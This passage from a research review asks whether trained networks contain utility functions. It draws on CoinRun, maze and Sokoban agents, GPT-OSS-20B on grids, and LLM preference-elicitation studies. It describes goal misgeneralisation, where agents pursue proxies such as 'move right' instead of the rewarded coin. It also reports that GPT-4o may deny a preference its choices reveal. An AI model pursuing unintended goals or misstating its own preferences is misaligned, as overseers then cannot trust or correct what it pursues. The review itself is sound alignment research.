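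Evidence on the other assumptions is mixed. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes recordings in which orbitofrontal cells responded less to the smell that signalled a juice after the animal had drunk its fill of that juice, as expected if the cells encode the juice's current value. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that suitable electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex biases or disrupts choices. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the inner part of the region left rats' choices intact. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, add that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. They favour the view that it represents the structure of a task, which an animal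 can use to predict many things, including value.

Hayden and Niv's most general objection is that we can measure value only through behaviour. Even if some cells matched an animal's preferences perfectly, we could not tell whether they carried value or only preference. They therefore want a signal that stays the same when an experimenter changes the animal's preferences without changing what the goods are worth, for instance by showing it one of them repeatedly. This demand is reasonable for economic value as they define it, but too strict for the claim about utility functions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is whatever represents the agent's preferences, so if repeated exposure makes a mouse prefer crumbs to cheese, its utilities have changed and an internal copy of them should change too. Their other objections still apply, because a signal that depends on the alternatives, or that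 only identifies the prize, would not be a utility function in a network either.

Artificial networks are easier to study than brains in some respects. Researchers can record and edit every unit, and they could run the test with combined offers on a trained network in an afternoon.

### Reading tasks from weights

The tests so far look at activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it processes an input. Rajcic and Søgaard looked at weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. They created two artificial tasks. In each, a network had to identify which of two clouds a point came from, and a straight boundary could separate the clouds. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of the tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. Neither kind of classifier did better than chance on networks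 left out of its training.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal. They acknowledge that the failure may also reflect the kind of classifier they used, which seems the more likely explanation. The weights determine everything a network does, so they must contain the information in some form, and anyone could recover it by running each network on points from both tasks and checking which ones it classified correctly. The information is harder to extract from the raw weights, because the units in a hidden layer of ten can be listed in about 3.6 million different orders without changing what the network computes. A classifier trained on only 1,000 examples may therefore fail to recognize that two networks do the same thing.

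The result also has little bearing on activations within one network. A probe on a single network compares the same units across many inputs, so the order of the units never changes. The experiment does suggest that a probe fitted to one network may be useless on another, even if both have the same goal. And because the networks only sorted points, they had no consequences to predict or outcomes to rank, so there was no utility function for the classifier to detect.

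### What training is likely to produce

Whether a network is likely to contain such a function depends on how it learned. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that capable systems will have to learn utility functions from examples. A system that plans has to compare imagined futures, and these don't come with rewards, so something in the system has to score them. A designer can write the scoring rule for chess, because the rules of the game define a win, but not for most of the real world. A rule that scored the latest observation would make a mouse sit and stare at its cheese, since looking away would count as losing it. A rule that scored the mouse's internal picture of the world would require the designer to know in advance how the mouse would represent cheese, and would run into de Blanc's ontological crisis if that representation changed.

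The first of these objections doesn't affect functions over whole histories, which can count cheese a mouse saw a minute ago. The argument also depends on the assumption that the system compares imagined futures, and a network that maps each smell straight to a move doesn't do this. Where the argument does apply, it predicts a learned function, which makes mistakes, unlike the function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A planner that searches for the highest score will tend to find those mistakes. If the function was never trained on wax cheese and scores it at 1.2, the planner will head for the wax.

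Alex Turner, another AI researcher, argues that such a function need not score reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he says that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the agent need not come to represent the reward or want it. If a designer rewards a mouse for reaching the cheese, training may strengthen "follow the smell", which refers to neither cheese nor reward. Turner claims only that training on reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue it, not that an agent never could.

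Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a training objective doesn't determine how a system meets it. They are replying to critics who say that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. By the same reasoning, a network trained only to predict text might contain a utility function, and training a network to maximise reward doesn't guarantee that it contains one.

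Millidge and Turner can both be right, because a network could learn a utility function that scores something other than its training reward. If a mouse is rewarded at the cheese, the function might score the cheese, the smell, anything yellow, or the reward signal itself. These all occurred together in training, so the experimenter has to separate them, for example by using yellow wax or giving the reward without cheese. The experimenter can then see which one the internal quantity follows.

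## Applying the tests to networks trained on games and navigation

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on networks that play simple games. The game's designer writes the reward function, so we know exactly what training rewarded and can check whether the trained agent pursues the same thing.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else is rewarded. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin on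 the way. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues something other than its training reward.

At least three functions fit the training levels equally well, because the coin, the wall and the right-hand end always came together. They make different predictions only in levels the agent never saw in training:

| Function | Training level | Coin in the middle | End wall the agent can pass through |
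|---|---|---|---|
| reach the coin | runs to the end | stops at the coin | goes wherever the coin is |
| stand at the wall | runs to the end | runs to the end | stops at the wall |
| move right | runs to the end | runs to the end | passes through and keeps going |

The agent reached a passable wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" is the best of the three functions. It is also more than a copy of the policy. The function has no terms for pits or enemies, yet the agent avoids both, as anything trying to move right must. The description is incomplete, though, because the agents missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

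When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. An agent that always ran right would have lost at most 0.2 of a possible 10 points per level on average. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coin evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the trained agent then collected coins anywhere. It had never seen a coin in the other 80%, so it was enough for training to separate the coin from the end of the level.

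### What the critic valued

Anyone looking for a CoinRun agent's goal inside the network would probably start with its critic. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference.

In levels with a passable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept walking all 114 times. Someone who took the critic's output to be the agent's goal would have wrongly expected the agent to stay there. This fits the earlier point that a critic guides training but the policy need not use it afterwards.

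Langosco and colleagues also tested whether Orseau's comparison between agents and devices could distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of ability. They used a small grid where each candidate goal was to reach one particular square. One policy kept going to the goal's old location after the researchers had moved the goal. Its path was about 8 million times more probable if it was pursuing some goal than if it was a mere device. Another policy had memorised a single path and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The method gave that policy only a 7% chance of being an agent. These results depend on a short list of candidate goals, and the researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the method can't determine what goals the CoinRun agents have.

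### Cheese, gems and spare keys

The same researchers trained a mouse to find cheese in randomly generated mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. So the small amount of variety that worked in CoinRun may not be enough elsewhere.

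*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds this maze so that the cheese goes to a random square with an adjustable probability $\alpha$ and to the corner otherwise. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its possible reward, so $\alpha$ limits how strongly training can penalise the wrong goal.

Features other than location can also stand in for the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had given it no reason to favour either colour or shape, so the choice must have come from the network or the learning algorithm. The agent behaves much like Rajcic and Søgaard's imaginary mouse that was really looking for something yellow.

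Their most interesting example for the question of utility functions involves keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. With 3 keys and 6 chests, the agent can open only 3 chests, so every key leads to a reward, and the highest possible total is the same whether a function counts keys collected or chests opened. The test levels reversed the proportions. With 6 keys and 3 chests, half the keys are useless, but the agent usually collected all of them before opening the last chest. Keys had been valuable in training as a means of opening chests, and the agent now treated them as if they had utility of their own.

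The agent also sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. A function that counts the keys the agent holds doesn't predict this behaviour, because the agent already has those keys. A function that rewards approaching anything that looks like a key predicts it better. This is a real example of the difference between a goal about observations and a goal about the world.

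### Inside the maze network

Langosco's team trained 15 maze networks, each with the cheese placed in a region of a different size. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Alex Turner, examined the internals of the network trained with cheese always in the top right five-by-five squares.

Mini and colleagues collected more than 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate, so the mouse has to choose between them. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes its behavior well. A simple statistical model given three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes. They conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

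A single utility function can also produce choices that vary with the maze. Suppose cheese is worth 1, the corner is worth 0.8, and each step multiplies the value by 0.9. If the cheese is 6 steps away and the corner 3, the cheese is worth $0.9^6\approx0.53$ and the corner $0.8\times0.9^3\approx0.58$, so the mouse goes to the corner. If the cheese is 4 steps away, it is worth 0.66 and the mouse goes to the cheese.

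This function counts only steps, since the mouse can't walk through walls. But Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese also predicted the choice after they controlled for the number of steps. Cheese that is close but behind a wall seems to attract the mouse more than the function predicts. We could add straight-line distance to the function, but it would then describe how the network responds to an image rather than what the mouse gains by arriving.

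The researchers next looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. They visually identified 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location, then replaced their activations with those from another maze. The most probable move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the cheese's location, though something else about the maze also has an effect.

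Changing just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the cheese out of the maze, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the average probability per step of heading straight for it. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits also gave only partial control. At 0.695 per step, the mouse has only a 3% chance of completing a ten-step route without a wrong move, although it can still arrive after making one.

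These edits change where the mouse looks for cheese. They are more like changing a belief than changing a utility, because nothing in them corresponds to how much the cheese is worth.

Another pair of interventions comes closer. Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Subtracting it from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the top right corner by extending the maze upwards. Adding this second vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

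If the vectors had raised and lowered two utilities, adding or subtracting either one should have changed the mouse's behavior. A simpler explanation for the cheese vector is that subtracting it hides the cheese from the mouse. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting it was often equivalent to removing the cheese from the maze. This would also explain why adding the vector has no effect, since the mouse can already see the cheese.

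When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, they got both effects without interference. These results favour several separate influences on the mouse's choice over a single scalar. A scalar could still exist later in the network, where the influences combine. To find it, an experimenter would need an edit that changes how many extra steps the mouse will walk for cheese by the same amount in every maze.

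### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network trained on a version in which the player loses 0.1 points for each step, earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and earns 10 for finishing the level. The network processes each image of the board several times before it moves. It learns from reward alone, without a built-in simulator or search procedure.

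The trained agent sometimes walks in circles before it pushes anything. The researchers found that its plan, as read by a probe, changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. An extra step reduces the reward by 0.1, so it raises the expected reward overall if it increases the chance of the final reward of 10 by more than one percentage point. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it used that option for more of its delays. Behaviour that seems to waste reward may therefore be evidence that the training reward describes the agent's goal.

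Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of the same design. They trained linear probes on its activations to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes trained on the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move.

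To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never use and to point the agent towards the long one. The agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer edited. When the choice was between routes for a box, the edits succeeded in 56% to 81% of levels. Edits of similar size from untrained probes also worked, but much less often, in about 30% of levels for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's.

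Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They have strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. Their evidence that it evaluates plans consists of examples, such as one in which the agent drops a blocked route and finds a longer one. But evaluation is the step that would use a utility function. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to find the value of each plan, but the probe didn't find it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value.

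A plan is a list of moves, and a network could produce good plans by linking each box to a target, without assigning a number to the result. To test for a utility function, an experimenter could give the agent a level it can't finish, where it can place either two boxes quickly or three after a longer walk. Under the training reward, the third box is worth up to ten extra steps. If the agent gave up the third box when it required more than about ten extra steps, and editing one quantity in the network could shift that threshold, that would be evidence that the network contains a utility function.

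### A value function without the cost of a step

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the Sokoban network, reads the plans directly from the network's 96 channels, without probes. Of these channels, 59 carry paths. Most path channels stand for one direction and are active at squares from which the agent or a box will move that way. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

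The weights between the channels show how the network builds a plan:

1. Paths begin at the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. They grow a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. A wall or other obstacle produces negative activations, which spread back along the path and erase it.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

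Taufeeque and colleagues argue that these activations resemble a value function because targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it, and the network follows the strongest path. They present the network as proof that mesa-optimisers exist. These are trained systems that pursue goals through their own internal reasoning.

Their analysis also shows that the resemblance does not extend to path length. Under the training reward, a route that is ten steps longer earns 1 less, which is as much as the agent earns for putting a box on a target, but the path activations do not record length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the shorter path is the first to connect a box to a target, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one.

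So the agent visibly prefers shorter paths, but the network doesn't represent that preference as a number. An engineer could not remove it by setting a step penalty to zero, and would have to change how fast the paths grow. In this respect the network is like the mouse with the card. The activations also apply to moves from particular squares, which makes them closer to action scores than to utilities for outcomes. The network may be a mesa-optimiser if internal planning towards the targets is enough, but the case for a utility function is much weaker.

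### A language model on a grid

The agents above learned their goals from rewards, but GPT-OSS-20B got its goal from the prompt. Arghal and colleagues told it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible, so a utility function that rewards reaching that square describes the instruction as much as the model. If the prompt counts as part of the observation, the function could instead reward doing whatever the prompt asks. An experimenter could distinguish between these two functions by asking the model to avoid the goal square.

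The researchers varied the size of the grid and the density of its walls. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on 7-by-7 grids to 79% on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% with no inner walls to 67% in the densest mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference in 300 pairs of grids. That rules out any large preference for a direction, so a function like "move right" would not have explained the moves.

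When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the useless key still distracted the model, as the opening section described, but only weakly, since about 3% of its moves were non-optimal. In a third kind of grid, with a useless key on one of two equally short routes, the model collected the key in 67% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of its training, perhaps on texts about games. But they also told the model in the prompt that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door, so the model's attraction to keys may come partly from the instructions. Removing that passage from the prompt, or calling the key a stone, would help distinguish these explanations.

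The coarse map that probes recovered from the model got about 70% of the squares right and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate map inside the model rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

This figure needs some caution because, with only four possible moves, many of the model's mistakes would count as correct by chance even on a wrong map. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), so the probe's map can't be exactly what the model uses.

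Other probes predicted the model's moves and its distance from the goal. After the model had reasoned, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model had reasoned, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Distance to the goal is the closest measure of value in this experiment, because the best achievable value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal. The distance probes were off by about three steps on average and explained less than half of the variation. Even a perfect distance estimate would have given only the value of a square, not the utility of reaching the goal.

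Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's choice by inserting activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Inserting them at one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while inserting them at all layers at once always did. But replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so we can learn little from that result about where the model makes its choice. The evidence of control is therefore weaker than for the maze network, where changing one activation could redirect the mouse.

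Lack of ability also complicates the tests. When the researchers hid each part of the grid until the agent came near it, the model backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. A stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, did the same. The researchers left this condition out of the main study because they could not tell whether the models lacked the skill or the goal.

### Comparing the agents

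| Agent | Function proposed | Behavioural fit | Internal evidence | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | move right | passes through the end wall 114 times out of 114 | critic values the wall and ignores the coin | coin still has some influence; critic disagrees with behaviour |
| Keys and chests | collect keys | gathers keys it can't use | behaviour only | chases keys it already holds |
| Maze network | cheese and corner, discounted by steps | explains why the choice varies between mazes | 11 channels track the cheese's location | straight-line distance matters too; each vector works in one direction only |
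| Sokoban | training reward | usually takes short routes; pauses to improve its plan | path channels hold plans and steer the agent | activations do not record the cost of a step |
| GPT-OSS-20B | reach the goal square in the fewest steps | 79% to 97% of moves optimal, depending on grid size | rough map and short plans; single-layer edits change nothing | useless keys attract it; the goal came from the prompt |

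## Applying the tests to language models' choices

GPT-OSS-20B got its goal in the grid world from the prompt. It is harder to tell whether language models also have preferences that don't come from a prompt. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between descriptions of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as language models get larger. The models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier, but much of the later work uses or criticizes the same procedure.

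### From forced choices to utilities

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write 500 outcomes as short texts, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
2. Show the model two of them, labelled A and B, ask which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and tell it to answer with one letter.
3. Ask ten times in each order, and record how often the model picks each outcome.
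4. Find a mean utility and a variance for each outcome that together best predict those frequencies.
5. Ask about more pairs, choosing those with similar means and few comparisons so far, and fit again. Asking about every pair would take 124,750 comparisons.

The fit relies on a random utility model, which assumes that an agent's utility for an outcome varies from one choice to the next. Here the utility of outcome $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. How often it picks $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap between the two means, measured against their combined spread:

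$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The agent picks $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1, \$10 has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18. Then $z=0.6/\sqrt{0.36}=1$, and $\Phi(1)\approx0.84$, so the model should pick the kayak about 84% of the time.

The scale of these numbers comes from how consistently the model picks one option over another, not from its choices between lotteries, so they are not yet von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. If a model always took \$11 over \$10, the numbers for the two would be far apart, even if the extra dollar would barely affect its choices between lotteries. Predicting those choices is therefore a separate test, which a fitted function could fail.

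### What the fitted utilities predict

Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. Random choices between each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rankings changed little when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

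Having few cycles is weak evidence by itself, since a model that ranked outcomes by the number of letters in their descriptions would have none. The lottery results are more informative. The researchers measured the utility of lotteries such as "50% chance of \$100, 50% chance of \$0" in the same way as other outcomes, then compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The gap was smaller in larger models, including for lotteries with unstated odds, which the model had to supply. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to a weighted average of the utilities of the possible candidates winning. These results support the as-if claim for the larger models, at least approximately.

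Another test used 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. If a model prefers one ending, the start that usually leads to it should have a higher utility. The utilities of larger models fitted this pattern more closely. Replacing the odds with implausible ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, made the fit much worse. Some of the elicited utilities are therefore partly values in the reinforcement-learning sense, because they include what the model expects to happen next.

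The models' choices over time don't fit a Markov reward, the simplest kind. When GPT-4o chose between \$1,000 now and larger sums later, its discounting was close to hyperbolic, meaning that each further month of delay removes a smaller share of the remaining value than the one before. If a payment in $n$ months counts for $1/(1+0.1n)$, the first month of waiting removes 9% and the twenty-first removes 3%. A Markov reward multiplies later rewards by the same $\gamma$ for every identical month of waiting, so it can't produce this pattern unless the observations include the date.

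The result that drew the most attention came from comparing how models value lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from each country and fitted a curve $U(N)=a\ln N+b$ for each. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference when asked directly. If two countries' curves have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{\Delta b/a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the vertical distance between them. With $a=0.5$, a distance of 1.15 gives a rate of 10, and a distance of 1.5 gives a rate of 20. Small changes in the fitted utilities can produce large changes in the rate, so the order of the countries is more reliable than the exchange rates.

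The researchers tested whether the utilities guide other answers by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is the paper's most direct evidence for the prediction claim, but it is a modest extension because the answers are still stated preferences, only given without a list of options. Smaller models did worse. Llama-3.1-8B named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time, and 30.0% after the researchers retrained it to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly.

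### What the procedure builds in

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't say that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues treat larger models' more decisive answers as a sign that preferences become more complete with scale. But the mouse that couldn't compare cheese with a warm nest would also have to pick a letter, and might pick decisively for some irrelevant reason.

Some models pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Averaging over the two orders turns this habit into a 50% preference, which the fit treats as indifference. The researchers defend this with the example of GPT-4o, which answered "A" in both orders when choosing between \$3,000 and a car, but chose the money in both orders when the sum was \$10,000 and the car in both orders when it was \$1,000. They also found that averaging helped the fitted utilities predict new choices in many models.

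This shows that the habit appears when neither option is clearly better to the model, which could mean indifference or a gap. Slightly improving one option, as in the crumb test, would tell them apart. If GPT-4o is indifferent at \$3,000, it should begin to favour the money at \$3,100. If it keeps answering "A" from \$2,000 to \$6,000, it has a gap, and a single utility function would imply preferences it doesn't have.

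Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that forced binary choices mix a model's preferences with other influences on its answer, so the measured gap between the values a model endorses and the choices it makes depends on how researchers ask the question.

Part of the fit is also automatic when a model answers with one letter. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With scores of 2 for "A" and 1 for "B", it picks "A" with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)\approx0.73$. Those scores can serve as utilities, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that such a choice has an exact random-utility representation. Every model therefore passes on a single menu and can fail only when the menu changes. In the standard version of this choice rule, for example, adding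 a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* therefore defines six indices of how well a model's choices conform to such restrictions and to the utility axioms. The fits in *Utility Engineering* face a comparable test, since each outcome's utility has to fit the model's choices in every pair that contains it.

The last built-in feature matters most for a claim about observations. The outcomes are descriptions of the world, but the model's own history in each trial consists of a prompt and a letter, so it never gets the kayak. If the model knew that its answer changed nothing, both letters would have the same expected utility under the fitted function, and a pure maximiser of that function would have no reason to prefer either. The answers are evidence of what Mazeika and colleagues call the model's stated preferences,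 and researchers need other experiments to find out whether the model acts on them.

### Adding more of a good thing

If a model prefers outcome A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. After human reviewers and another model, GPT-5.5, checked the ladders, 100 remained. The researchers then compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each.

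This produces a sequence of seven win rates for each ladder and statement. The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of sequences in which the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
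| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over 16 model configurations was 59.5%. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so they could tell the order of the steps. Win rates usually rose along the ladders, with some dips. The models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, and most consistent about life and species.

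Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated coherence, that scale doesn't produce it, and that reasoning matters more than scale. Results from the GPT-5.4 family support the claims about scale and reasoning, because the middle-sized model scores higher than the largest and all three models score higher with reasoning on. But turning reasoning on made GLM-4.5 less consistent. The researchers also acknowledge that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

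They describe a dip as a failure of transitivity, which is too strong, because a cycle in the usual sense requires the win rate to fall from above one half to below it. Suppose a statement has mean utility 0 and variance 0.5, and a ladder's fourth step has mean 1 and variance 0.5. Under the random utility model, the fourth step beats the statement $\Phi(1)\approx84\%$ of the time. If the fifth step has a higher mean of 1.2 but a variance of 1.5, it wins only $\Phi(0.85)\approx80\%$ of the time. So a language model whose choices fit the Thurstonian equation exactly can still fail the strict test, even if better steps always have higher means.

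A sequence that stays flat also passes, because the win rate only has to avoid falling. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but also the lowest share of sequences with a statistically significant trend, 58%, so part of its score may reflect answers that didn't respond to the ladder. At the other extreme, GLM-4.5's base model, which was trained only to predict text, scored 10.1%. The researchers took its win rates from its probabilities instead of counting answers, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

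The results are therefore compatible with cycles in under 1% of triples. Noise affects close comparisons most, and neighbouring steps of a ladder are often close in utility, whereas three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes an asteroid strike and a kayak seldom are. A utility function may summarise a model's strong preferences well but its weak ones badly. The step number still helped predict new comparisons in about 95% of ladders, so the as-if claim holds as an approximation.

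### Putting a price on preferences

Choices between pairs show which option is preferred, but a utility function should also give consistent answers about how much it is preferred. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this using money in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. In their study, the model reads a description of a person and judges what that person would pay. Because the preferences are the person's, the experiment tests whether one utility function fits the model's judgments, not whether the model has goals.

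They asked two kinds of question. One asks for the most the person would pay for an item. The other presents two items with prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. If the utility of buying item $x$ at price $p$ is $U(x)-p$, the answer to the second question should be

$$[U(y)-q]-[U(x)-p]$$

where $y$ is the second item and $q$ its price. Suppose the model judges that the person would pay \$400 for a flight listed at \$300 and \$450 for one listed at \$380. The first flight leaves the person \$100 better off and the second only \$70, so the second should have to be \$30 cheaper. If the model answers that it would have to be \$5 cheaper, no single $U$ fits all three answers.

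The researchers tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, averaging 15 answers to each question so that random variation would not look like inconsistency. For every model, they rejected the hypothesis that one utility function fitted the average answers in all nine groups of questions. The best-fitting function was off by 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. In direct comparisons, answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. In 2% to 12.5% of cases, the model clearly preferred opposite offers under the two kinds of question.

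Part of this inconsistency might come from the assumed formula, which ignores budgets and the fact that an extra dollar matters less to richer people. But for price differences of about a hundred dollars, those effects seem too small to explain the hotel results. Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, but they point out that people are inconsistent about prices too. A test designer could avoid asking for amounts. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers what a model would pay for features of a hotel room from its choices at varying prices. The inferred amounts fit a utility function, but only because the researcher assumes one when estimating them.

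### The axioms in models that reason

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence directly. Across several model families, models that generated a chain of reasoning before answering satisfied these axioms more often than models that answered immediately. They consider economic experiments on models without reasoning "fundamentally ungrounded" because these models often lack coherent preferences to measure.

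They then studied one reasoning model, Qwen-3-4B, in detail. When it chose between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure sum. Its utility for money was almost linear, and it took stated probabilities almost at face value. This is expected utility maximisation in its simplest form, with utility equal to the number of dollars.

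How the model reached its choice matters for the internal claim. A reasoning model can write out the expected values and pick the larger one. It then combines a utility with a probability to choose, like the maximising mouse and unlike the mouse with the card. But the utilities come from the prompt, as amounts of money, and the model may have learned the rule from textbooks. An experimenter could test whether it treats its own preferences the same way by offering gambles over outcomes without prices, such as the kayak and the horse, and checking whether the model assigns them consistent numbers in its reasoning.

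The good behaviour was also fragile. When Tak and colleagues prompted the model to feel fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Adding a fear vector to its activations had a milder effect, and the model still gambled more as the payout rose. Even with no emotion induced, it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, as people do with Ellsberg's urn. One utility function over histories could fit all these choices by treating a frightening prompt as part of the history, but an observer would need to know in advance which words change the ranking.

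### Whether the preferences motivate anything

A mouse that prefers cheese to crumbs should work harder for cheese. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models likewise work harder for what they prefer. They first used the random utility procedure to measure seven models' preferences on four subjects: religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit with an average accuracy of 0.944, so the elicited preferences were coherent.

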